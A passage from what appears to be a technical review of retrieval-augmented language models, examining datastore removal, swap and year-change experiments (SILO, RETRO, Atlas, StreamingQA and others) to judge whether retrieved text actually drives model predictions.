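Removing the datastore makes the predictions worse in every domain, whichever way the model uses it. On average, the kNN-LM closes 91% of the gap between SILO's network and Pythia. News, emails and clinical notes raise that average because the kNN-LM outperforms Pythia on them. In the four domains where SILO still trails, the datastore closes only 55% of the gap.

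Datastore size doesn't explain which domains gain most. The email datastore, with 45 million tokens, more than halved perplexity, while the books datastore, with over a billion, reduced it by only a tenth. Emails and news repeat names, headers and quotations, so their datastores often contain a close match. SILO's network had also trained on out-of-copyright books, which may have left less for the books datastore to add. In 2019, a books datastore lowered perplexity by 14 points for a network trained on Wikipedia rather than books.

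Within a single domain, though, more text helps steadily. On Wikipedia validation text, the kNN-LM's perplexity fell from 19.7 without a datastore to 16.8 with 51 million tokens, 15.0 with 410 million and 14.1 with about a billion. With retrieval in context, perplexity fell only from 19.3 with 51 million tokens to 18.9 with 410 million, and was no better with 1.2 billion. Even with a billion tokens of retrieved text, the kNN-LM didn't match another version of SILO whose training text included Wikipedia, which scored 11.1 with no datastore.

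Retrieval in context gained less partly because it relies more on SILO's network, which is weak on unfamiliar subjects. Using a single block also limited its gains. When Min and colleagues averaged the predictions from ten blocks, perplexity on news validation text fell from 14.8 to 13.5, though each prediction took about ten times as long. The kNN-LM's perplexity was still much lower, at 7.1. The small gains from retrieval in context therefore depend partly on the set-up, and later systems use stronger networks and several passages.

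Min and colleagues also tried ten text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% without a datastore to 71.1% with one, compared with 70.8% for Pythia. This is weaker evidence about retrieved text than the perplexity results, because they chose the datastore for each task and also let the kNN-LM count a wider set of words towards each label. The two setups may therefore have differed in more than whether they had a datastore.

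### Replacing the network or the encoder

In a kNN-LM, the network both predicts words and encodes contexts as the vectors used for the search. Poor performance at either task could limit SILO in an unfamiliar domain.

Min and colleagues tested the effects of SILO's encoder and its next-token probabilities separately by replacing each with Pythia's. They compared all four combinations, using datastores of 205 million tokens. Replacing SILO's probabilities improved perplexity considerably when the encoder was fixed, while replacing the encoder made relatively little difference when the probabilities were fixed. SILO's network could therefore find useful neighbours in subjects that it predicted badly by itself.

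Adding a datastore for an unfamiliar subject can improve predictions a lot but still fall short of training the network on that subject. This is because, even when retrieval works, the final prediction also includes the network's own prediction, which remains poor.

### The Harry Potter test

Adding a whole domain changes millions of entries at once. Min and colleagues ran a narrower test on the seven Harry Potter novels to simulate an author withdrawing a series. They used each novel in turn as the test text and built two datastores from a large collection of books, one with the other six novels and one with none of the series. Both datastores contained 1.024 billion tokens, so a difference in size can't explain the result. Neither contained the test novel, so the model could not look up the passage it had to predict.

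Average perplexity was 17.4 without a datastore, 16.5 with the datastore that lacked the series, and 12.9 with the one that included it. The series accounts for 3.6 points of the 4.5-point drop. Its six novels are a tiny part of the datastore's billion tokens, but adding them lowered perplexity four times as much as adding all the other books did.

Including the rest of the series in the datastore lowered perplexity for every novel. The drop ranged from 2.2 points for the first book to 4.3 for the second. Pythia's average perplexity was 10.1, but it had probably trained on the test text, because the Pile contains the novels.

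This is one of the clearest tests of a datastore's contents, because the network is fixed, the datastores are the same size, and the weights were trained on text that excludes the novels. Removing the series returns perplexity most of the way to its level without a datastore, so neither the weights nor the remaining books could replace it. The other books help only a little, which fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding that unrelated works bring little benefit for literature in general.

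The test is a limited model of what happens when an author opts out. It covers a single series, and the seven results are not independent because the novels share characters, places and invented words. This overlap also makes the other volumes unusually helpful, as the *Azkaban* example in the previous section suggests. Removing a news article or textbook might matter less, because the datastore could contain many close substitutes.

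The test also measured only perplexity on the published novels. Min and colleagues did not have the models write passages and check them for copying. A model without the series in its datastore might still write about Harry Potter, using other books that mention him.

Finally, the datastore consisted only of books, and in the main experiments each domain had its own datastore, so the search never had to pick out the right subject from a mixture of news, code and medical notes. Min and colleagues left a single datastore covering all domains to future work.

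### Sources within web-scale datastores

Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built such a mixture in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. Their datastore, MassiveDS, has 1.4 trillion tokens, 83% from general web pages and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. They placed the three best retrieved passages in the input of Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared the full datastore with nine smaller ones, each from a single source. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, MedQA uses medical exam questions, and MMLU covers many school and professional subjects.

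| Test | No datastore | Code only | Best single source | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 64.2 | 72.9 (Wikipedia) | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 26.4 | 34.6 (Wikipedia) | 34.6 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 36.1 | 39.8 (books) | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 45.9 | 48.3 (Wikipedia, books) | 49.3 |

Retrieving irrelevant text, in this case code, left the scores within half a point of those without retrieval, while retrieving from Wikipedia raised scores on the two factual tests by about eight points. As in the GPT-2 experiment, a gain required text on the right subject. The full mixture roughly matched or beat the best single source on all four tests, so that text did not need its own datastore. The search drew mostly on suitable material from the mixture. For Natural Questions, it returned Wikipedia and web pages more often than their share of the datastore would predict, and for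 MedQA it favoured scientific papers.

Perplexity fell too, from 4.09 to 3.50 on general web text and from 7.18 to 6.57 on scientific papers. Shao and colleagues found that this gain depended on repeated wording, as the results on legal text had also suggested. When they filtered out every document that shared a run of eight tokens with the text to be predicted, much of the gain disappeared, but not all of it. The same filter made little difference on Natural Questions. A drop in perplexity therefore needs closer examination, covered in the next section, before one can attribute it to the content of the retrieved text.

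Single-source tests show what each source can do alone, but not how much the full datastore would lose without it, because other sources may contain the same facts. Shao and colleagues also did not test general web pages alone, so the only evidence of what those pages contribute is indirect, from the four points by which the full datastore beat Wikipedia on TriviaQA. Measuring the loss would mean deleting one source at a time from the full datastore. This would take little compute with their method, because they search once, retrieve far more documents than they need, and filter that list afterwards.

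*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a datastore called CompactDS, which contains 380 billion words from filtered web pages, educational texts, mathematics, papers, forums and other sources. In preliminary experiments, removing the four sources that had contributed least (preprints, books, code and Reddit) lowered performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 1.8%. The effect is small, and because the sources were removed together, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

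The single-source results also show why a source's value on its own may be a poor guide to what it adds to the full datastore. Books were among the four sources removed, yet a datastore of books alone raised the average score across all tests from 48.3 to 49.9, a larger gain than eight of the other eleven sources gave. Other sources in the full datastore could presumably supply much of what the books offered.

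Adding sources can lower a score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.9 without retrieval and 52.7 with a datastore of mathematical text. With all the sources, using the same search and again retrieving three passages, it scored 50.3, presumably because passages from other sources replaced better ones. When Lyu and colleagues used a more accurate second search and ten passages, the score with the full datastore rose to 55.9. How much a source appears to help therefore depends on the search as well as the text.

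The full datastore raised the average scores of networks newer and larger than those of 2019 to 2023, from 48.3 to 55.1 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 68.8 to 71.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B network already answered many more questions correctly from its weights, so the datastore had less to add. On GPQA, that network scored higher without the datastore in all three sciences. In chemistry, it scored 50.8 without the datastore and 45.4 with it.

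## Does the effect come from what the retrieved text says?

A datastore can improve a model's predictions even when it contains only text the model has already trained on. In 2019, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues gave a network such a datastore, and perplexity fell. If removing a datastore makes predictions worse, the cause may therefore be something other than the loss of the information in its text. Test passages may also have leaked into the datastore, so that the model only had to copy them.

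### Datastores built from the network's own training text

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for the cause of this gain. They trained a network of 268 million parameters on Wikipedia and built a datastore of nearly 150 million entries from the same text. Adding the datastore lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10.

Their explanation starts with the network's last block, where an attention layer produces a vector and a feed-forward layer transforms it. The output layer then compares the result with one stored vector for each word in the vocabulary and gives high probabilities to words with similar vectors. A kNN-LM's search makes a similar comparison, but it uses the vector from before the feed-forward layer, and its datastore holds thousands of vectors per word.

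To find out which difference mattered, Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a small matrix containing one vector per word. They trained this matrix on the same text, kept the rest of the network frozen, and mixed the matrix's predictions with the network's.

| Second predictor | Vector it reads | Perplexity of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.75 |
| Datastore | Before the feed-forward layer | 19.10 |
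| Trained matrix | Before the feed-forward layer | 20.35 |
| Datastore | After the feed-forward layer | 21.10 |
| Trained matrix | After the feed-forward layer | 20.69 |

The matrix recovers 1.40 of the 2.65 points without retrieving anything. Xu and colleagues put this at about 55% of the gain, although these figures give 53%. Used alone, the matrix predicts worse than the network, with a perplexity of 22.58. It helps because it takes its input from a different layer, so it presumably makes different errors, and averaging the two predictions reduces them. The datastore also benefits from using a different layer, since it lowered perplexity by only 0.65 points when its search used the same vector as the output layer.

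The search method also affects the predictions. An exact search through millions of vectors is slow, so kNN-LMs use an approximate one that misses some true neighbours and rounds the distances. Xu and colleagues expected these errors to hurt performance, but exact search gave a worse perplexity, 19.74 compared with 19.17. They suspect that the imprecision keeps the datastore from fitting the training text too closely.

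The third factor is the temperature, a number that divides the similarity scores before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the weight over more neighbours. In some settings, the default temperature made perplexity up to 3.7% worse than the best temperature did. An experimenter who changes the search software or the temperature together with the datastore could therefore mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the text.

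These factors don't explain the whole gain. Giving the matrix more vectors per word didn't consistently improve results, whereas perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew. Simple memorisation doesn't explain the gain either, because mixing in a second network that had overfitted the training text didn't help.

Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, ruled out another explanation, that the output layer is too limited to express the kNN-LM's predictions. They searched for input vectors that would make the layer reproduce those predictions, and found vectors that gave a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the kNN-LM and 20.13 for the language model alone. They also trained a small network to predict each stored next word from its context vector. Replacing the datastore with this network gave a perplexity of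 18.68, which is 45% of the improvement the datastore gave.

Retrieval may also help the model use facts that appeared in training alongside irrelevant details. Chiang and colleagues tested this with invented sentences that named a villager, gave a description, and then named the villager's child. When the test sentences left out the description, GPT-2 XL often failed to predict the child's name. A datastore of the training sentences lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69, and the small network lowered it to 10.76, but they write that the reason for the benefit is "not fully clear".

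### Separating the mechanism from new text

About half of the gain in these experiments was available without retrieval. That figure doesn't apply to a datastore on a new subject, because a replacement matrix trained on the network's old text contains no information about the new text. Training the matrix on the new text would solve this, but it would also store that text's content in the matrix's weights.

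In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 124 million parameters to imitate a datastore's predictions. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 24.89 alone, 15.62 with the datastore and 13.36 with the imitation. They tuned the imitation's weight in the combined predictions but fixed the datastore's at 0.25, which favours the imitation. For medicine, finance and law, they trained new imitations on text from each field.

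Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, trained a similar imitation that reads the main network's context vector instead of the text itself. *MemSFT* (2026) applies the idea to specialist question answering. These results show that a smaller network can absorb a datastore, but they provide little evidence about whether the content of the retrieved text matters.

A better control keeps the search and fills the datastore with old text. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) includes one for a German-to-English translation network. Each key in the datastore represents a German sentence and the English translation so far, and its value is the next English word. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

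| Text to translate | No datastore | Datastore of old training text | Datastore from the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39.91 | 40.22 | 54.35 |
| Law | 45.71 | 46.74 | 61.78 |
| IT | 37.98 | 40.27 | 45.82 |
| Koran | 16.30 | 17.99 | 19.45 |
| Subtitles | 29.21 | 29.23 | 31.73 |
| Average | 33.82 | 34.89 | 42.63 |

On average, old text added 1.1 points and domain text added 8.8, so about an eighth of the gain didn't require new text. The old text had 770 million tokens, several times as many as the largest domain datastore, so size doesn't explain the larger gain from domain text.

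The share of the gain that was also available from old news translations varied widely between domains. It was 2% for medical text but more than half for the Koran, where the domain datastore held only 450,000 tokens. If the Koran datastore had only been removed, and not swapped, the whole gain would have seemed to come from its text, even though the news translations could provide most of it.

### Datastores on the wrong subject

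In *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the same kind of translation system with a deliberately mismatched datastore. They tuned the settings for one domain and its datastore, then translated sentences from another domain. They also built an adaptive version, in which a very small network determines how many neighbours to use, if any, based on their distances and how many different words they suggest.

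| Test sentences | Version | Matching datastore | No datastore | Wrong datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Standard | 52.52 | 39.99 | 25.82 (IT) |
| Medical | Adaptive | 56.21 | 39.99 | 37.78 (IT) |
| IT | Standard | 44.81 | 38.35 | 15.79 (medical) |
| IT | Adaptive | 47.68 | 38.35 | 30.09 (medical) |

(The prose and the table caption in Zheng and colleagues disagree about which datastore went with which test. The scores without a datastore fit the arrangement shown here.)

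The wrong datastore did great damage in the standard version because λ forces the model to use it. The limit on perplexity described earlier does not limit this damage, since the model writes its own translation and one wrong word changes the context for every word after it. The adaptive version can ignore poor neighbours, and with it the IT datastore lowered the score for medical translations by about 2 points instead of 14.

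These scores also show why a swap should be paired with a removal test. Replacing the medical datastore with the IT one lowered the standard score by 26.7 points, of which 12.5 came from losing the medical text and 14.2 from harm done by the IT text. Someone who ran only the swap would have overestimated the medical datastore's contribution by more than a factor of two.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison on larger networks, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their "Wiki" datastore holds 610 million tokens of news, Wikipedia articles and reviews, and their "Math" datastore holds 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table gives perplexities.

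| Network | Wikipedia text: none / Wiki / Math | Textbooks: none / Wiki / Math |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 / 9.74 / 11.33 | 7.90 / 8.75 / 7.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 / 9.32 / 10.37 | 5.36 / 6.03 / 5.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 / 9.29 / 10.49 | 5.64 / 6.41 / 5.59 |

The matching datastore lowered perplexity in all six cases, and the mismatched one raised it. Adding just any second predictor was therefore not enough to lower perplexity. Geng and colleagues chose λ for each datastore on text that matched it, so tuning could not hide the harm from a mismatch. It may have hidden that harm in the work of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who retuned λ for every test.

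The matching gains are modest, however. For Mistral-7B on textbooks, the Math datastore lowered perplexity by less than 1%.

### How much of RETRO's gain is copying?

A matching datastore may help only because it contains the words of the test text. In the extreme case, the test document itself is in the datastore. On a Wikipedia benchmark, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched the full datastore of about 1.8 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that part of this drop came from copies of the test text that their filters had missed.

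To measure such leakage, they split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten closest training passages for each chunk. They found the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of those passages. They then discarded chunks with long shared runs to compare RETRO with an ordinary network on text that was increasingly unlike the training data.

RETRO benefited more from leaked text than the ordinary network did. But it also predicted better than that network on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with any retrieved passage. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest fraction of the gain, and that RETRO could generalise from the retrieved text in a "non trivial" way.

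Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, measured overlap for each token instead. They built their own RETRO, with 425 million parameters and a datastore of 52 billion tokens, and ran it with retrieval on and off. For each token in the test text, they counted the tokens in the longest run ending there that also appeared in a retrieved passage. A count of zero means the token was in none of the passages, and a count of one means it was in at least one passage but never after the same preceding token.

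Retrieval lowered the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) by 11% overall, with reductions of 42% on code and 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the overall reduction came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved passages. On tokens with no overlap, retrieval helped in some places and hurt in others, and on balance it raised the loss slightly. Where the overlap count was five, the average loss with retrieval was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap, which suggests that the model was copying.

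The two measurements are compatible. Suppose a test chunk contains the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the search returns "Kampala became capital of Uganda in 1962". The longest shared run is "capital of Uganda", three words, so Borgeaud and colleagues would treat the chunk as free of leakage if the rest of it shared nothing longer. Norlund and colleagues would give "Kampala" a count of one, because the word appears in the passage but not after "is". An improvement in predicting "Kampala" would therefore count as generalisation in the first analysis and as overlap in the second.

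The disagreement is over interpretation. The token-level results weaken the claim that RETRO generalises, since short matches could explain much of its gain on chunks with little overlap. But overlap isn't the same as leakage, and it doesn't show that the model ignored the passage's meaning. A model that correctly uses a fact about Kampala from a passage will usually produce a word that appears there, and neither method can distinguish this from copying a stock phrase.

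Norlund and colleagues' test data also contained many near-duplicates of retrieved passages, which would add to the copying they found. Their model was small, and they expect larger versions of RETRO to improve mostly on tokens without overlap, though they did not test any.

### Changing the amount of overlap

In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) varied word overlap directly by changing how the search chose passages, while keeping a RETRO model and its datastore fixed. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with passages chosen for similar meaning, and 8.95 with passages chosen for shared words using BM25. Choosing passages by shared words made the reduction in perplexity about 60% larger, even though the model had trained with passages chosen by meaning.

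A drop in perplexity can therefore depend heavily on shared wording. Question answering may depend on it less, since filtering out text with shared wording made little difference to Shao and colleagues' results on Natural Questions.

Learning to copy may still help a model use evidence. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) trained several RETRO-style versions of a 345-million-parameter network. During training, each version had a different cap on how many tokens a 64-token input chunk could share with its retrieved passages. At test time, every version received ordinary passages with no cap.

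Raising the cap on shared tokens made little difference up to 32, but perplexity dropped sharply above that. Versions trained below the threshold also did worse on Natural Questions, even though they received passages for each question, apparently because they had not learned to use them. A removal test on one of these versions would show little effect because of its training, not because of the quality of the evidence.

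Exam questions can leak by appearing on a web page in the datastore, perhaps with their answers. The developers of Atlas, a retrieval-in-context model with 11 billion parameters, checked for this on MMLU. They inspected passages that repeated an unbroken stretch of at least three quarters of a question, and estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked. When they filtered out the suspect passages and ran the model again, its score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%.

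Leaked questions therefore account for little of Atlas's score. A similar model trained without retrieval scored 43.5%, although the gap between it and Atlas also reflects differences in training. The filter would miss a reworded question, but it tests leakage more directly than a perplexity comparison because it removes only the suspect passages and leaves the weights and questions unchanged.

### Better predictions and worse answers

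A datastore can lower perplexity without improving answers. Geng and colleagues tested their two datastores on 22 tasks, which they divided into memory tasks and reasoning tasks. They expected pattern matching to be enough for memory tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

They report that a datastore helped on most of the memory tasks, but the gains were small and uneven. Llama-2-7B's average over the nine tasks rose from 71.4% to 71.8% with the Wiki datastore, and Llama-3-8B's stayed at about 73.5% with the same datastore.

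One of the larger gains came from using mathematics textbooks to classify film reviews. On reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Llama-2-7B scored 79.7% alone, 79.5% with the Wiki datastore, which includes film reviews, and 82.6% with the textbooks. In an example of this kind, the retrieved textbook passages were unrelated to the text being judged, but the words that followed them happened to be positive. Geng and colleagues call the model's correct answer in that example a coincidence.

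On most reasoning tasks, the datastores did harm. These are Llama-2-7B's scores on three of them:

| Task | No datastore | Wiki | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |

The Math datastore of mathematics textbooks lowered the models' perplexity on other textbooks but made them score worse on mathematics problems. Many of the differences were small, and the stronger models lost less. Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score fell only from 45.7 to 45.6 with this datastore.

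Two examples show how the errors arise. The first question was about the largest supermarket chain in the UK, and the network alone correctly answered "Tesco". The datastore returned a passage in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and the combined model answered "Asda". The second question was how many instruments there were in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The network alone correctly answered 11. The datastore returned a passage about scheduling in which the next token was 10, and the combined model answered "10".

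In both cases the retrieved text changed the answer, and removing the datastore would restore the correct one, so the text drives the output by the test described earlier. But neither passage supports the answer it led to, so a causal effect is not enough to show that the model used the text as evidence.

Poor retrieval is only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues built datastores that contained the test questions and their answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA. Perplexity on Natural Questions fell from 112.6 to 8.9, but the model still got more than half of the answers wrong. A model can give the right word a much higher probability than before and still rank another word above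 it.

### Controls for a removal test

Four additions to a removal test address these alternative explanations:

- Fill a datastore with text that the network trained on, and tune it in the same way. Its gain estimates what a second predictor adds without new information. This matters most for subjects that the network already handles well.
- Use a datastore of the same size on another subject, once with λ unchanged and once with λ retuned. The unchanged run shows the harm from irrelevant text, and the retuned run shows whether that text can help at all.
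- Filter out passages that share long runs with the test text, and report the remaining gain separately for tokens that do and don't appear in the retrieved passages.
- Score answers as well as perplexity, and check whether the retrieved passages support the answers that changed.

The Harry Potter test meets the size condition, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from repeated names and phrases or from knowledge of the story. The test with legal text is weaker on this point, because it didn't filter out the stock phrases that legal documents share.

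Even with all four controls, a model might produce the right answer because the passage helped it recall something already stored in its weights. Ruling that out requires a datastore that gives a different answer to the same question.

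## Do answers follow the index when it is replaced by one from another year?

Copies of Wikipedia from different years often give different answers to the same question, such as who the president of Peru is. An experimenter can build an index from each of two copies, run the same model with both, and check whether its answers change with the year. Both indexes contain genuine text, and the experimenter can look up in advance which answer each one supports. The search method and the use of a second predictor stay the same, so neither can explain a switch from the old answer to the new one. If the answer changed after the network was trained, the retrieved passage can't merely have helped the model recall the new one either.

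### Eighty-two world leaders

Lewis and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on a model they had trained on Natural Questions with a Wikipedia index from December 2018. They built a second index from December 2016 and listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between the two dates. They then asked the model who held each position, once with each index.

| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
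|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model mostly named the leader from the year of its index. If the weights alone had determined the answers, the two rows would be identical. With the 2018 index, the model named the former leader in about ten cases, but the weights may not have overridden the retrieved text even then, because a 2018 article will often mention the previous office-holder. A 2016 article can rarely name a future one, which may be why the model made the opposite error less often with the 2016 index.

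The answer matched neither leader in 26% of cases with the 2016 index and in 20% with the 2018 index. Lewis and colleagues don't report whether the search had found the right passage in those cases. They also didn't ask the same questions without an index, so we can't rule out that the model's weights stored some of the leaders' names. If so, removing the index would have changed fewer answers than swapping it did, the pattern labeled "compensation" in the four-result table.

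### Atlas and its closed-book baseline

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran a larger swap using fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They trained Atlas on 248 such questions with the 2017 answers and a 2017 Wikipedia index, then tested it on 806 others with either the 2017 or the 2020 index. They also did the reverse, starting from the 2020 answers. As a baseline, they trained T5, the 11-billion-parameter network on which Atlas is built, to answer the same questions closed-book. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with each year's answers.

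| Answers in training | Index in the test | Atlas, 2017 answers | Atlas, 2020 answers | Closed-book, 2017 answers | Closed-book, 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The first two rows come from the same model weights. Replacing the 2017 index with the 2020 one lowered the score on 2017 answers from 57.7% to 10.2% and raised the score on 2020 answers from 1.5% to 53.1%. Swapping in an older index also worked. After training on 2020 answers, Atlas gave the 2017 answer to 50.1% of the questions when it had the 2017 index.

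The experiment covers every combination of training year and index year, so it also shows that the index influenced Atlas's answers far more than the training did. Using the index from the right year raised the score by 47 to 56 points. Training on answers from the right year raised it by about 7.5 points, whichever index Atlas used.

The closed-book scores show that most of these answers were not in the weights. T5 gave only 12.1% of the 2017 answers even after training on that year, and it did worse on 2020, probably because its original training text was older. Izacard and colleagues trained T5 separately rather than switching off retrieval in Atlas, so this baseline isn't strictly a removal test. But Atlas scored so much higher that the index must have supplied most of its correct answers.

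It also means that the weights contained little that could override the index. Atlas's scores on wrong-year answers were all close to its closed-book scores: 10.2% against 12.1%, 1.5% against 2.9%, 4.2% against 3.6%, and 3.5% against 4.8%. Atlas may have followed its index only where its weights had no answer, or it may have always followed the index but sometimes picked an outdated fact from it, since a 2020 article on Walcott still mentions Arsenal. The totals fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require comparing the closed-book and swapped-index answers to each question.

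The effect of swapping indexes also depends on the questions. Izacard and colleagues also trained and tested Atlas on Natural Questions with Wikipedia copies from five dates. With the full training set, the score was 64.0% with the copy from December 2018, close to when Google collected the questions, and 59.6% with the copy from December 2021. The difference is only 4.4 points, presumably because most of the questions have answers that stay the same. Some answers do change. For example, the reference answer to when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022, so a model that correctly follows an index from after that win would be marked wrong.

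### A new index for ordinary questions

Real questions are more varied than templates about office-holders and footballers. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) tested whether Lewis and colleagues' result extends to real questions, such as who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA. They separated questions whose answers had changed since 2018 from those whose answers had not.

Their retrieval system was Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which finds passages and extracts the answer from their text. They had trained it on Natural Questions, whose answers date from around 2018. They ran it with an old copy of Wikipedia and with a new one, and then trained it further on newer answers. They gave a closed-book network the same further training. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

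| System | Knowledge source | Trained on newer answers | 267 stable questions | 209 updated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Wikipedia, December 2018 | No | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Retrieval | Wikipedia, February 2021 | No | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| Retrieval | Wikipedia, February 2021 | Yes | 28.1 | 17.2 |
| Closed-book | Text up to February 2019 | No | 28.8 | 5.3 |
| Closed-book | Text up to February 2019 | Yes | 28.1 | 6.7 |

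The new index raised the score on updated questions by 4.3 points, or about nine questions. Further training added another 5.7 points, or about twelve. Zhang and Choi conclude that replacing the corpus is not enough to keep such a system up to date.

DPR copies its answer from a retrieved passage, so even though it was trained on old answers, it can't give one that exists only in its weights. Any outdated answer it gave with the 2021 index was in a passage from 2021, which is quite possible because Wikipedia articles also record the past. Either the search missed the current answer, or the system found it and selected something else. Zhang and Choi don't report how often the search found the current answer, so the size of each problem is unknown.

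The further training could have helped with both, because the method retrains the search component as well as the part that selects the answer. It probably taught the system to find or prefer recent information rather than storing the new answers in the weights, since the closed-book network gained only 1.4 points from it. In that case, the weights did limit the effect of the update, but by influencing which text was chosen rather than by replacing the information in it.

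The contrast with Atlas also has simpler explanations. DPR answered only about 27% of the stable questions, so even a perfect update would have left it far below Atlas's scores. Atlas had also been trained on questions with changing answers, always with an index from the matching year, which may have taught it to take the current answer from the index.

On the stable questions, the closed-book network did as well as the retrieval system, and changing the index made almost no difference. A year-swap experiment should leave these questions out, because mixing them with the others would make the measured effect smaller.

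### Search failures that look like override

An experimenter can separate a failed search from an override by giving the model the right passage directly. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) did this with news. Its datastore held about 11 million articles from 2007 to 2020, and its questions were ones people might have asked during 2020. Half were about recent events, including one on the name of the US government's plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine (Operation Warp Speed).

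One experiment compared a stale network, whose news training stopped at the end of 2019, with versions that had also trained on articles from 2020. All of them could search the 2020 articles. The main system read 64 retrieved passages for each question. The scores below are F1 scores on machine-written questions about recent events. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

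| Network | With passages from the search | With the right passage supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | 56.2 | 72.7 |
| Updated with each month's articles | 57.8 | 73.3 |
| Trained on all articles up to the end of 2020 | 57.0 | 73.4 |

When given the right passage, the stale network scored within a point of the others. It lost 16.5 points when it relied on the search. Nearly all of its shortfall therefore came from the search, and there was little sign that its old weights contributed. The pattern was the same for questions written by people, on which the stale network scored 38.0 with the search and 56.8 with the right passage.

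For recent machine-written questions, the top 20 passages contained the right one 57% of the time. When Liška and colleagues trained the search component without the dates of questions and articles, this fell to 43%, and the median gap between the passage it found and the right one grew from 41 days to 1,101. A search that returns a three-year-old article will often lead to a three-year-old answer, which someone looking only at the output could easily mistake for an answer from the model's weights.

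Newer weights still helped a little when the search was poor. In an older retrieval system that combined the answers from 20 passages, a retrained network scored 36.9 and the stale one 33.9. Liška and colleagues suggest that an up-to-date network can make up for some search errors. They also found that closed-book answers were better, and the search less accurate, for questions about frequently mentioned people and organisations.

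StreamingQA only partly tests whether retrieved text overrides what a model has learned, because much of it concerns new events rather than new answers to old questions. For example, a model trained on text up to 2019 has learned no other name that would compete with "Operation Warp Speed". Liška and colleagues also added the 2020 articles to the older ones instead of replacing them, and left conflicts between old and new answers to future work. In a preliminary comparison on questions about older events, one of their systems scored 49.4 when the fact was unlikely to change and 43.5 when it might. The search was also more accurate for the facts that were unlikely to change.

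Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, gave Google Search to a much larger network, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Its training data ended in November 2020. On 80 SituatedQA questions about facts from 2021 onwards, its score rose from 15.8% closed-book to 22.4% with search. On the full question set, it rose from 26.3% to 28.1%.

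Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that conflicts between the weights and the retrieved text kept the score on recent questions low, but their figures don't establish this. Search helped more on the recent questions than on the full set, narrowing the gap between them from 10.5 points to 5.7. The remaining gap could exist without any conflict, because the weights can't help with recent facts. The sample of 80 recent questions is also small. The gain of 6.6 points is about five questions, and the score of 22.4% has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

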